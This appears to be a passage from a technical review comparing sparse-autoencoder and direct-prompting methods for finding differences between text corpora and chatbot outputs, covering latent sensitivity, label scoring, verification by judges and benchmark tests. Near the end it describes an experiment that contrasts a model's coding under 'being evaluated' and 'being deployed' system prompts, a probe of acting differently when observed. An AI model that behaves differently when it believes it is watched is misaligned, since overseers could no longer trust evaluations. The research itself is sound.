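The problem is usually milder in whole documents than in single tokens. A document counts as having a latent if the latent fires on even one token, and a text about algebra may well contain a passage where the general latent fires. In the first example, the algebra latent would also be near the top of the list, with a difference of +0.15. An analyst seeing more algebra in A and more mathematics in B would have reason to suspect absorption. Jiang and colleagues list absorption as a limitation of their method but do not measure how much it affects their results.

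Absorption is a special case of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those it is known to fire on. The effect on a frequency difference is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of documents that have a property, s the share of those in which the latent fires, and r the share of the other documents in which it fires by mistake. The latent frequency is sp + r(1 − p), so if s and r are the same in both corpora,

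f_A − f_B = (s − r)(p_A − p_B).

The measured difference is therefore smaller than the true one. With s = 0.5 and r = 0, a true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.025 and falls below the threshold. The problem is worse if s differs between the corpora. Suppose 30% of the documents in each corpus have the property, but the latent fires in 80% of those documents in A and only 50% in B. The measured difference is then 0.09, even though the property is equally common in both corpora.

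To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen snippets in which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. They left out the latent's label because a wrong label would make a good latent look insensitive. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

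They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor quality in the new texts does not seem to explain these failures. People who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

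This suggests about 6% of well-labelled latents miss at least half of what they should catch. The true share could be higher, because the test excluded rare latents and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the SAEs of this size.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. This is a drawback for corpus comparison, where larger dictionaries help by covering more properties. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary of about 65,000 latents recovered known differences better than the one with 16,000, apparently because the extra coverage mattered more than any loss of sensitivity.

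### Sensitivity to wording

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. They tested whether a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase of it. On GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, rare latents did so 64.5% of the time when k was 32 and 49.7% when k was 128. Quadrupling the dictionary size changed that rate by less than two percentage points. The rate for common latents hardly fell as k increased.

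Many rare latents only just rank in the top k, so a paraphrase can stop them from firing. In one case where k was 128, a latent fell from 128th to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, so it no longer fired. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A larger k includes more of these borderline latents.

This matters when two corpora express the same content in different words, as two chatbots answering the same prompts often do. If a latent's activation is just above the cutoff for one chatbot's phrasing and just below it for the other's, the latent will appear to show a difference in content when only the wording differs.

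It is unclear how much this affects the Goodfire SAE. Its average of 121 active latents is close to the worst setting in the GPT-2 test, but the SAE applies its cutoff differently. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations into a single vector, whereas max-pooling gives a latent a chance to fire at every token. The size of the effect also varied between models. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare latents still fired on 92.9% of paraphrases with the larger dictionary and k = 128.

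### Testing labels against where latents fire

Jiang and colleagues tested how well labels match latents on three corpora of 1,000 texts each: the Pile, biology abstracts, and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. For each corpus, they sampled 100 latents that fire in more than a tenth of the documents. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every document and decided whether it had the property in the label. They then compared its answers with where the latent had fired, using the F1 score:

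F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision (P) is the share of documents with the latent active that the judge marks as fitting the label. Recall (R) is the share of documents fitting the label in which the latent is active. F1 is high only if both are high.

The test covered both Llama readers, 70B and 8B, whose SAEs the team believes had the same design, dictionary size and training data. With fresh labels, the larger reader did better than the smaller one on GPT-5's replies but not on the other two corpora. With stock labels, each reader's scores were similar across all three corpora, though the smaller reader's were more spread out.

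Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents are fairly robust to a change of subject matter, and that better F1 scores will require better SAEs rather than larger readers. The stock labels score similarly across corpora, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot relabel. But this shows only that the labels are about equally good on each corpus, not that they are good. The team draws no conclusion about how much relabelling raises F1.

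F1 does not distinguish a bad label from an insensitive latent. In the absorption example, the mathematics latent fired in 100 of A's 300 mathematics documents and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is one third, so its F1 is 0.5. Changing the label to "mathematics other than algebra" would raise F1 to 1 without changing the latent. That label would be better for comparing corpora, but a language model is unlikely to find it because the ten random documents it sees without the property may not include any algebra.

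F1 also depends on how common the property is. If a latent fires in half of all documents and its label also fits half of all documents, F1 will be about 0.5 even if the two are unrelated. If both proportions are a tenth, it will be about 0.1. The test covered only latents that fire in more than a tenth of documents, so it provides little evidence about rare ones, which performed worst on paraphrases.

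### How far to trust a label's score

Scoring each label and discarding the worst, as the team's earlier post did, works only if a latent gets roughly the same score each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with four common scores:

- Simulation: a language model uses the label to predict the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
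- Detection: the model uses the label to decide in which texts the latent fires.
- Fuzzing: the model decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the right ones.
- Purity: the score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that fit the label.

They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value near 1 means that each latent keeps its score. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and a value near zero means that the score says almost nothing about which latents have good labels. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

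| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The random choice of example texts greatly affects all four scores, while the wording of a label has little effect on three of them. On both models, the ten latents with the best simulation, detection or purity scores in one draw of texts overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. A filter based on a single draw would therefore keep a different set of latents each time.

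Average scores don't reveal this problem. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while individual latents changed rank. Comparing the labels doesn't reveal it either, because labels from different runs were similar by standard text-similarity measures even when their detection scores were far apart.

Some of the instability may be specific to the setup. Van der Ben and colleagues used 32-token snippets, at most 267 latents per condition, and a single model for all the scoring. A score can also rightly change between corpora if the latent responds to something different in the new corpus. The intraclass correlation is low whenever latents have similar scores, even if each score changes only a little.

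They recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before relying on it, and treating the results with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the top latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. For a corpus comparison, this would mean labelling and scoring the same 200 latents several times. Jiang and colleagues describe only one round of labelling, using ten documents on which each latent fires, so a different draw of documents could change some labels and which hypotheses reach the judge.

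## Asking a language model for the differences directly

Direct prompting needs no latents, but a language model that reads only a few documents at a time can easily report differences that arose by chance. Most methods therefore add steps that test or combine the model's suggestions.

### Proposing from ten texts and checking on hundreds

Zhong and colleagues built their 2022 system around GPT-3, whose prompts could hold 2,048 tokens. This left room for five texts from each corpus and the start of a sentence for GPT-3 to complete, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A typical completion would be "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second describes a group, so nobody could check it on a single text. To prevent such completions, Zhong and colleagues blocked GPT-3 from writing the word "group" and cut off each completion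 at the first comma or full stop.

Five texts per side is a very small sample. Suppose a property occurs in 12% of corpus A and 7% of corpus B, like the example latent that fired in 120 and 70 documents. If five texts are drawn at random from each corpus, the property appears in more of A's texts 36% of the time and in more of B's 18% of the time. The other 46% of draws are ties, usually because none of the ten texts has the property.

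Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two corpora apart. They filled some of GPT-3's prompts with texts from the 5% or 20% that the classifier labeled most confidently, and others with texts from the whole corpus. GPT-3 wrote 60 candidate hypotheses in total. Choosing the most typical texts makes a real difference easier to spot, but it also makes the corpora look further apart than they are.

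A second model, the verifier, then tested the candidates on more representative texts. Given one text from each corpus, it answered a question such as whether sentence A is more positive, then answered again with the texts swapped, so a verifier that always answered yes would score one half. The system estimated the classification accuracy (CA) of each candidate from 400 random pairs and returned the five with the highest estimates. For the property with frequencies of 12% and 7%, the true CA is 0.525. Even if the verifier made no mistakes, the standard error would be about 0.010, so 400 pairs are barely enough to distinguish this property from chance.

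Neither model had been trained for this task, so Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 hypotheses, such as "loves school" and "supports universal healthcare", and had GPT-3 write texts that fit each one. Crowdworkers removed the texts that did not fit. The researchers then trained the proposer to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that did not, and the verifier to pick the text that fits a given hypothesis.

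The benchmark consisted of 54 text classification datasets, each with a human description of what the texts in its positive class have in common. The researchers rated five descriptions per dataset without knowing which version of the system had written them. The table gives the share of datasets where at least one of the five had the same meaning as the human description, or close to it.

| Proposer | Verifier | Close match |
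|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, no extra training | No | 7% |
| The same model | Yes | 31% |
| The same model after training | Yes | 61% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters after training | Yes | 76% |

Adding the verifier more than quadrupled the success rate without changing the proposer. Memorised training examples don't explain the later gains, since a proposer that could only repeat the 302 hypotheses reached 19%. But the benchmark is fairly easy in one respect, because a good description fits most of the positive class and little of the negative class, and few differences between two versions of a chatbot are that large.

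The system did produce useful findings, such as that spam in one dataset "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own work messages, all with links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the links were removed.

### Adding the user's question

Two corpora usually differ in many ways that don't interest the analyst. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a description of what the user wants to know and where the texts came from. One of the two criteria they use to score each hypothesis is validity, which is the average certainty that the hypothesis is true of a text from A, minus the same average for B. With yes-or-no answers, this is the difference between the fractions of texts in A and B for which the hypothesis is judged true.

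Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2. Suppose a user asks how high-scoring essays differ in writing style from low-scoring ones. "Achieves higher scores" is valid but doesn't answer the question. "Write in first person" gets a 2, and "use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it only hints at style.

The system prompts the proposer with the question and samples from both corpora, repeating this with different samples until it has 60 hypotheses. A smaller model then checks each hypothesis on individual texts, and the system drops any with a p-value above 0.001. This cutoff is close to the Bonferroni threshold for 60 tests, which is much less strict than the one for 65,536 latents.

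To test whether the question helps, Zhong and colleagues built 300 pairs of artificial corpora, each with a decoy. In one pair, every text in A might be in English and every text in B in French, while A has more about sport and B more about art. If the question is about topic, a description of the languages counts as wrong. These are the shares of correct answers with GPT-4 as the proposer:

| | With the question | Without it |
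|---|---|---|
| With checking | 27% | 15% |
| Without checking | 8% | 5% |

The question and the checking both help, but 27% is low for planted differences that affect at least 60% of the texts. The scoring was strict, because the system could submit only one hypothesis and a merely similar description didn't count.

The researchers also collected 675 real problems, such as comparing airline reviews by first-class and economy passengers. On a sample of these, they rated 79% of hypotheses fully relevant when the proposer had the question and 52% when it didn't. One finding was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The difference was 16 percentage points by the crowdworkers' count.

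This finding also suggests a risk that a model will guess differences without reading the texts. If it knows which reviews are about a budget airline, for example, it could guess that they complain about legroom. Checking removes wrong guesses, but the remaining hypotheses may still tend to be ones anyone would expect. The lists can also be repetitive, because the system checks each hypothesis separately. For one set of reviews, it returned one hypothesis that staff were rude and unprofessional and another that they were rude and unhelpful.

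In direct prompting, the analyst's question guides the search from the start. The SAE pipeline can also use a question, but only in the prompt that summarises the top 200 latents. If the analyst asks about tone and the best tone latent ranks 300th, the summary won't include it.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Random samples of chatbot replies make the models harder to compare, because if one reply is about pasta and the other about taxes, most of the visible differences come from the prompts. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) instead compare two models' replies to the same prompt. They call the traits that distinguish models "vibes" and describe each as an axis, such as formal to friendly.

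GPT-4o reads five prompts at a time, each with replies from two chatbots, and lists the axes on which the replies differ. After 20 prompts, it condenses the lists to the axes that appear most often. Two other models then judge which reply in each pair is further along each axis. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and the system records a tie if the judge's answer depends on the order. The system drops an axis if the two judges rarely agree or if neither chatbot has a clear lead.

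A language model is likely to keep reporting the most obvious differences. To find others, VibeCheck uses a simple classifier to guess from the scores which chatbot wrote which reply. It then gives GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier got wrong and asks for axes that are not yet on the list.

Dunlap and colleagues tested this on conversations in which users had compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. After one round, the classifier identified the models 69% of the time, compared with 72% using ten generic axes written in advance. After three rounds, it reached 80%. Much of the benefit therefore came from revisiting the pairs that the first list didn't explain. The final list included Llama's humour, its use of bold and italics, and its less frequent comments on ethics.

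In another test, VibeCheck found eight of the ten differences that human annotators noticed between human and GPT-3.5 answers. It missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts and takes questions too literally. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models in general. They also warn that repeated runs can produce different axes.

Three rounds of 20 prompts cover only 60 pairs of replies. A trait that appears in 2% of one model's replies would turn up about once, and the step that keeps only recurring differences would probably remove it.

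Pairing also requires documents that correspond to each other, such as chatbot replies to the same prompt. Newspaper articles from two different decades don't come in such pairs. An analyst could match them by subject, but the comparison would then not show changes in which subjects the newspapers covered.

### Turning thousands of notes into ten hypotheses

Jiang and colleagues adapted VibeCheck's first stage as the baseline for their SAE method. Their version covers the replies to every prompt rather than a small sample. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash compares the target model's reply with the other models' replies and lists properties that only the target's reply has. It gives each property a category, a short description and an estimated impact.

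This condition is hard to meet with nine other models. Suppose the target offers further help in 50% of its replies and each of the others in 10%. If the models behave independently, the target is the only one to offer help on 19% of prompts. Jiang and colleagues' rule for latents compares frequencies over the whole corpus, so it would give a difference of 40 percentage points.

Notes can also accumulate when the models don't differ. If models A and B each use an analogy in 30% of their replies, independently of each other, then A alone uses one on 21% of prompts, and B alone does on another 21%. A list of only A's distinctive properties would wrongly suggest that A uses analogies more than B. To prevent this, Kempf and colleagues' improved pipeline records differences in both directions and drops any group of notes where fewer than 65% point to the same model.

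Jiang and colleagues condense the notes in two ways. In the first, LLM-S, a language model summarises the notes from 100 prompts at a time, giving each pattern a rough frequency and one or two examples. For 1,000 prompts this produces ten summaries, which a final prompt merges into at most ten hypotheses.

The frequencies are the model's estimates, because no program counts the differences. Each round of summarising can also lose detail. A difference noted on three of every 100 prompts could be missing from all ten summaries, even though 30 notes describe it. The SAE method tallies differences across the whole corpus before it discards any, and a difference of this size would just reach its threshold of 0.03.

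The second way, LLM-C, uses clustering. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into ten clusters. A language model then labels each cluster from the five descriptions closest to its centre. If every prompt produced five descriptions, there would be 5,000, and each label would be based on about 1% of its cluster on average. Because the number of clusters is fixed at ten, descriptions of a rare difference have to join a larger cluster, where they are unlikely to be near the centre. The embeddings may also reflect subject matter, which could put "explains a recipe step by step" and "explains a tax form step by step" in different clusters.

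*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) gives some evidence on both approaches from a related task, sorting errors in machine-written text into types. Prompting a language model to group the errors worked well for strong models on small datasets, but not for weaker models or larger datasets. Groups from standard clustering algorithms agreed poorly with human annotators' groups. Even good results lost some detail. For a pizza-ordering system, the method merged "wrong topping" and "wrong variables" into "Entity Mislabeling", which is less helpful to someone trying to fix the orders.

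### Putting both corpora in one prompt

The simplest method is to put all the documents from both corpora into one prompt and ask the model how the corpora differ. This avoids the intermediate summaries, and the documents in one corpus don't have to correspond to those in the other. Two corpora of 1,000 replies each, at 300 tokens per reply, total 600,000 tokens, which fit only in very long context windows. Larger corpora still have to be sampled or split.

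A language model may not weigh every document equally, even when all of them fit in its context window. The closest evidence comes from the test in which Jiang and colleagues planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian with emojis, in a collection of 1,000 texts. They gave a language model the collection in one prompt and asked for up to ten correlations between different features. They repeated this with the texts in ten different orders. The model found the planted combinations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output.

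That test was about correlations within one corpus, and the planted texts made up only about 1% of it. Large differences between two corpora should be easier to find. But the order of the documents has nothing to do with how the corpora differ, so an answer that changes with the order is unreliable. Shuffling the documents several times and keeping the hypotheses that recur would help, but the model would have to process everything again each time.

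### A separate hypothesis for each topic

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) combines paired replies with stricter testing to find out what else changes when someone modifies a model. The method first sorts the prompts into topics. For each topic, a language model reads 20 prompts with replies from both the original and the modified model, then writes one hypothesis about how the replies differ. Working by topic makes it easier to notice a difference that appears only in medical questions, for example, when other differences appear everywhere.

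A second language model tests each hypothesis on replies to new prompts from the same topic. It scores one reply at a time, without information about which model wrote it, from 0 to 100 for how well the reply matches one side of the hypothesis or the other. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random reply from one model scores higher than a random reply from the other. This is the same idea as CA, and 0.5 again means chance. The system keeps only hypotheses that pass a significance test with the false discovery rate held at 5%.

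In one test, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They then checked whether hypotheses from the 35 topics that were not about the persona described it. In every run, at least one of these hypotheses described the persona correctly, and on average 65% of the topics produced a correct description.

The system also found a side effect that would have been hard to predict. After ten small edits to its factual knowledge, a model often described entertainers as political figures connected with the USSR or Albania. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

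In a third case, the modified model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the system wrote 135 hypotheses about how the modified model differed from the original, and none passed testing. Such testing matters because a language model that is asked for a difference will usually supply one, whether or not it exists. When the prompts were instead passages to complete, about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed. These described the modified model's answers as vaguer and less accurate. The result therefore depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

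The hypotheses that pass tend to be long. One lists narrative asides, contradictory claims and problematic statements for one side, and step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency for the other. The test favors long hypotheses because every additional clue helps to identify the model. A hypothesis can therefore pass even if some of its clauses are wrong, and there is no single frequency to report for it. The 2022 system avoided this problem by ending each hypothesis at the first comma. Pope and colleagues instead have a language model break the hypotheses down into themes, but they don't test the themes.

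### The range of a language model's descriptions

Direct prompting can find any property that the language model can detect and describe. This includes differences of degree, such as one reply being more cautious than another when both are cautious, which a latent that fires in both replies would not show. Prompting can also find combinations of properties, and omissions such as a reply that never answers the question. It doesn't require training an SAE or finding one that suits the corpora, and the analyst can switch to a better language model as soon as one is available.

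The disadvantage is that there is no record of which properties of the text the model compared. An SAE has a fixed dictionary, so if hedging is missing from the results, an analyst can look up the hedging latents and see how often they fired in each corpus. If hedging is missing from a prompted model's answer, the two corpora may hedge equally, or the answer may have missed the difference. The analyst can write a hypothesis about hedging and have a judge check it, but only after thinking of hedging.

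## Checking a description, and tests on known differences

The same check works for a hypothesis about hedging whether it came from a latent, a prompt or the analyst. A language model, called the judge, reads every document in both corpora and marks the ones that contain hedging.

### How the judge counts

Jiang and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Its prompt contains one hypothesis and one document, but not the name of the corpus the document came from. The model writes three to five sentences of reasoning and then answers yes or no. It must consider implicit as well as explicit signs of the hypothesized property, and answer no if unsure. If a document comes close to having the property, the model must also describe a version that would have qualified.

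Let J_h(d) be 1 if the judge answers yes for hypothesis h and document d, and 0 otherwise. The verified difference between corpora A and B is

V(h) = (1/|A|) Σ J_h(d) − (1/|B|) Σ J_h(d),

where the first sum runs over the documents in A and the second over those in B. If there are several other corpora, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest of their rates, as they do for latents.

The verified difference can be far from the latent's own frequency difference, because a label never describes its latent perfectly. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can matter, using the separation score S. Let Z stand for the latent firing and Ẑ for the text fitting the label. Then

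|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / q.

Here m is the lower of the precision and recall of the match between label and latent. The value q is the smaller of the share of texts where the latent does not fire and the share that do not fit the label.

The latent that fired in 120 documents of A and 70 of B has a separation score of about 0.145. Suppose its label fits about as many documents, so q is about 0.905. If m is 0.9, the two scores can differ by up to 0.11, so the label's score is at least 0.035. If m is 0.8, they can differ by up to 0.22, so the label's score may not be positive. A good label is therefore enough when the difference between the corpora is large, but a small difference needs to be checked separately.

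A single number also doesn't show what kind of difference there is. Kempf and colleagues point out that 10 percentage points could mean a habit that appears on a tenth of prompts, always in A's reply, or one that appears on every prompt, in A's reply 55% of the time and in B's 45%.

### Scoring a whole list

To compare methods, Jiang and colleagues also score complete lists of hypotheses. The verification rate is the share of a method's hypotheses with a verified difference above 1 percentage point. This threshold is lower than the 3 points required for a latent to reach the labelling step, and chance alone can often produce a difference this large. The table shows how often a hypothesis would pass if the two corpora had the same underlying rate, with 1,000 unrelated documents in each. The last column gives the difference needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

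| Share of documents with the property | Chance of passing | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 22% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 32% | 4.4 points |

Chance differences are somewhat smaller when both models answer the same prompts, because their replies tend to share properties. The threshold is also harder to pass by luck when the target is compared with nine other models. If all ten have the same underlying rate, the target has the highest observed rate only about one time in ten, and it leads by more than a point even less often.

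In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested LLaVA-Next, a model that can process images, against Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built from. Four of the SAE's hypotheses passed, two of them with differences of only 1.3 and 1.4 points. The 1.3-point difference is in how often replies contain strings of corrupted characters. The paper doesn't give the rate for each model, so a reader can't tell how strong this evidence is. If the judge found corrupted strings in 13 of LLaVA-Next's replies and none of Vicuna's, the evidence would be strong, since 13 coin flips all land the same way only once in about 4,000 tries. If it found them in 113 and 100 replies, the difference would mean little.

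The verification rate gives a difference of 1.3 points the same weight as one of 46. The average verified difference avoids this, but *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* averages only the hypotheses that passed the threshold. A method with one hypothesis at 40 points and nine failures would still average 40, so the two scores need to be read together.

Coverage measures how much of the target corpus the list describes. Jiang and colleagues define it as the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis is true of the target's reply and of no other model's reply.

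Coverage can be high even if the hypotheses describe no real differences. Suppose two models share ten habits, each appearing independently in 30% of either model's replies. On 91% of prompts, the target's reply will show at least one habit that the other model's reply lacks, even though the models behave identically. If the target is compared with nine such models instead of one, the figure falls to about 11%. A simple correction would be to recalculate coverage with another model as the target and see how much it drops.

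### Errors that more documents won't fix

The judge also makes mistakes. If it misses some documents with the property and accepts some without it, at the same rates in both corpora, the verified difference shrinks, just as it does for an insensitive latent. Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a difference where there is none. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 3% of short replies and 6% of long ones. If one model writes short replies and the other writes long ones, the verified difference would be 3 points for a property that neither model's replies have.

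A program can check the judge's results when the property has a fixed form. In the Gemini comparison, Kempf and colleagues' judge found that the hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% of new prompts, fairly close to the 13.9% that a pattern search had found in the preview's replies. But tables are among the easiest properties to recognise, and a pattern search cannot count instances of sarcasm. Kempf and colleagues recommend checking important hypotheses by hand.

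The same model may also write the hypotheses and judge them. In Jiang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both for the SAE pipeline and the prompting baselines, and it also wrote the replies in the comparison on coding problems. If it mislabels dry humour as sincerity, it will probably make the same mistake when judging, and the count will appear to confirm the label. This affects both routes, so it casts more doubt on the size of the differences than on which route found larger ones. Using a second judge, as in VibeCheck, would be a safeguard, and ideally that judge would come from a different company.

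Jiang and colleagues judge the same documents that produced the hypotheses, which also exaggerates the differences. Suppose each corpus has 1,000 documents, and many latents each fire in about a tenth of all documents, with a true difference of 2 percentage points between the corpora. By chance, about 23% of these latents will pass the 3-point threshold. Their measured differences will average about 3.8 points, nearly double the true value. In a fresh sample, the same latents would average 2 points.

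The exaggeration probably favours the SAE slightly. Its pipeline selects latents by their difference in frequency, which is almost the same quantity that the judge measures. Direct prompting selects properties by how often they appear in a model's notes, which is less closely related to the judge's measure. The bias is small compared with differences of 20 or 40 points, but it matters for differences near the threshold.

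*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues for generating many hypotheses and then testing them formally. It notes that an SAE's concepts come from its original training on an outside corpus. The sample therefore had no influence on the dictionary, and an analyst can test every latent on the full sample, with a correction for the number of tests. But the final sentences in Jiang and colleagues' pipeline need to be tested on new documents, because a language model writes them after reading documents from the sample.

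Kempf and colleagues use new prompts for their main scores. Movva and colleagues' test on held-out texts is close to a verification rate with a stricter threshold. HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses, and none of the three baselines had more than 24.

### Tests with a known answer

Even a perfect judge can't show whether a method missed the main difference between two corpora. Testing this requires corpora whose main difference is known in advance. Jiang and colleagues built two sets of such corpora.

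The first set contains chatbot replies in different tones. A model answered 500 prompts as a "helpful AI assistant" and again under instructions to be, for example, casual, sarcastic, cold and factual, or a radical conspiracy theorist. Each test compares the replies in one tone with the ordinary replies, and the correct answer is the tone. The second set contains film descriptions labeled by genre. Each test compares the descriptions from one genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it, and the correct answer is the genre.

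It is unclear which model wrote the replies in the first test. The paper names GPT-4o in one place and Gemini 2.5 Flash in another. The earlier post, which may describe an earlier version of the test, says a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote existing replies. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison between methods, since any of these models can be sarcastic when instructed and both methods were applied to the same texts.

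Jiang and colleagues score descriptions by surface similarity, a measure they adapted from Movva and colleagues. GPT-5 compares a method's description with the correct answer and rates the two as the same in meaning (1), related (0.5) or unrelated (0). The team repeats this five times and averages the results. The examples in the prompt are fairly generous. "Has a topic of the sports" and "has a topic of sports team recruiting new members" count as the same, and a description about relations between political figures counts as related to one about international diplomacy.

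For the SAE, Jiang and colleagues scored the five latents with the largest frequency differences. For direct prompting, they gave GPT-5 both corpora and had it describe the top difference in one sentence. These are the average scores:

| | SAE, top five latents | GPT-5, one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Films | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The two methods score almost the same on tones. With 14 tones in the paper's list, the gap of 0.02 is equivalent to about half of one tone moving from "related" to "the same". Direct prompting did better on films, but the paper's main text gives only the SAE's scores, and GPT-5's are in an appendix. The paper gives no error margins for the averages. A score of 0.75 could mean that half the genres matched exactly and half were related, or that three quarters matched exactly and a quarter were missed completely.

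The post gives the top three latents for some of the comparisons. The labels below are shortened.

| Known difference | First latent | Second latent | Third latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-conscious tone | Ethical concerns and safety warnings | Boundaries around inappropriate content | Polite hedging |
| Funny tone | Young adults' social activities | Offensive or flirtatious content | Friendly, casual teaching |
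| Action films | Action plots and confrontations | Villains rising to power | Introducing new story elements |
| Crime films | Film recommendations or plots | High-stakes heists | Introducing a detective |

The SAE found safety warnings and action plots immediately. For crime films, the first label would fit any genre, and the next two suggest crime without naming it. For the funny tone, none of the three labels mentions humour, and an analyst who saw only them might conclude that the replies were about parties and flirting.

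These examples may help explain the result for films. Genres have common names, so GPT-5 can write "crime films". The SAE's labels come from chatbot conversations, where text about a film is often part of a recommendation. Its latents also tend to respond to parts of a genre, such as heists and detectives, rather than the genre as a whole.

Both methods can recover a large difference. But every reply in a tone corpus follows the same instruction, and every description in a genre corpus belongs to that genre, so GPT-5 could have found most of these differences from a few documents, without estimating frequencies. The tests are therefore little evidence that either method would find a habit that appears in 12% of one model's replies and 7% of another's, which is where counting should help most.

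### Five labels against one sentence

The comparison is uneven in several ways, and they don't all favour the same method. The SAE produces five labels, and GPT-5's instructions are to use the closest match when a description contains several items, so the SAE is apparently scored on its best label regardless of the other four. If each label had an independent 40% chance of matching, at least one of the five would match 92% of the time. The advantage is smaller in practice because real latents overlap, but GPT-5 had only one sentence to name the difference.

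However, the test covers only the first part of the SAE pipeline. The labels appear to be the stock ones, and no language model merged them into a hypothesis. A summariser given "heists" and "detective" together would probably write "crime". GPT-5 also scored its own descriptions, which could favour wording like its own. GPT-5 is more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jiang and colleagues use for the rest of the study, so the film result doesn't show that their usual prompting baselines would also beat the SAE.

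A description can also score lower on this scale for being more informative than the expected answer, as happened with the question-and-answer latent for the "organized" tone. Scoring against the full instruction would have been fairer.

A fairer test would compare one sentence with one sentence, or five with five, and use a scorer that wrote none of them. Movva and colleagues offer some further evidence from three synthetic tasks with known answers, where HypotheSAEs recovered the reference hypotheses better than all its baselines, by at least 0.06 in F1. But they train the SAE on the texts under study, so its dictionary fits those texts better than a general-purpose one would.

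### Repeating the tests with a smaller reader

Jiang and colleagues repeated the tone and film tests with Gemma 2 2B as the reader model, using one SAE with about 16,000 latents and another with about 65,000. Both recovered some of the known differences, but their average scores were notably lower than the Llama SAE's. The larger of the two scored better, which the team takes as a sign that a diverse set of labels is important.

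Dictionary size can't explain the whole gap, because the larger Gemma dictionary has about as many latents as the Llama one. Gemma 2 2B is a much smaller model from a different family, and this version wasn't trained to follow instructions. The Gemma labels also came from a different source, the public website Neuronpedia. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores. Relabelling both dictionaries with the same model and the same documents would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

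## Comparisons on real model outputs

Real chatbot replies are a harder test than sarcastic tones or film genres because the differences can be small and nobody knows them in advance. Jiang et al. and Kempf et al. each tested both approaches on such replies and reached different conclusions.

### One model against nine, and one against one

Jiang and colleagues made six comparisons in three settings. First, they compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts, looking for traits that only that model had. Second, they compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model it came from, on 1,000 chat prompts. Third, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve 2,000 coding problems with no system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message), with the system prompt "[You are being evaluated]", and with the system prompt "[You are being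 deployed in production]".

Each method could propose up to ten hypotheses. The baselines were LLM-S, which summarises notes on each prompt, and LLM-C, which clusters them. The table shows the average verified difference, in percentage points, for hypotheses that passed the 1-point threshold, with the number that passed in brackets. The averages are calculated from the paper's lists of passing hypotheses.

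| Comparison | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine models | 32.9 (4) | 10.7 (3) | 14.7 (5) |
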